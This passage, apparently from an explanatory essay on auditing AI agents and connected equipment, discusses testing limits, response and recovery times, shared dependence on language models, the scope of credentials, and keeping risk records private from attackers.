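Tests of limits should cover the equipment as well as the software. A technician can send a set point of 4 °C and check that the server refuses it. To test the second thermostat, the technician has to let an empty room warm up and see whether the compressor starts. Many owners will put off this second test because it takes time and interrupts work.

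Response time needs two figures, the time to stop the cause and the time to recover. L3Harris could end the flood by blocking two sites, and flights resumed the same evening. CrowdStrike stopped its update quickly, but its customers needed days to recover. Recovery from a deliberate attack can take even longer. Hospitals that lose their usual systems in a successful attack work without them for more than 24 days on average, according to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*.

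Shared dependence is the hardest of the six to measure. An owner can list its own suppliers, but it may not know that two of them rent servers in the same data centre or use the same language model. The hospital study shows that outsiders can measure some of the effects once a shared system has failed. Finding the dependence before a failure usually takes someone who has information about many companies. According to Stein, some regulators already monitor how far critical organisations rely on a few language models.

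### Objections to a fuller record

A researcher can use software to count a million tools in a few weeks, but somebody who knows the warehouse has to fill in a fuller record such as that table. A count may be good enough to give regulators an early warning. But it can mislead even about a trend, as it did when the number of decoys grew, so regulators would need to check a sample of whatever is growing.

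Owners may also fill in the record wrongly if, like PocketOS, they don't know what one of their tokens allows. A record based on what each credential permits would be more reliable than one based on what the owner intended, but someone has to find all the credentials first. The record also goes out of date whenever an employee logs in to a new site in the agent's browser.

Combining the six entries into one score would make agents easier to compare, but it would bring back the problem with Huang's grid, where very different agents can end up with the same total. If a manager needs a single figure, the largest loss that one control point could cause is probably the most informative, because it doesn't let 40 harmless sensors outweigh one dangerous login. But it's an estimate that depends on the owner thinking of the worst case.

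An accurate record would also be useful to a thief, since it lists the accounts that matter most and how long the staff take to respond. Mladenov and colleagues had a similar problem with their scan, so they published their code but not the addresses of the equipment, which attackers could have used to choose targets. They offered other researchers totals for each country or network instead. A company could likewise keep the full record private and give its insurer or regulator only what they need.
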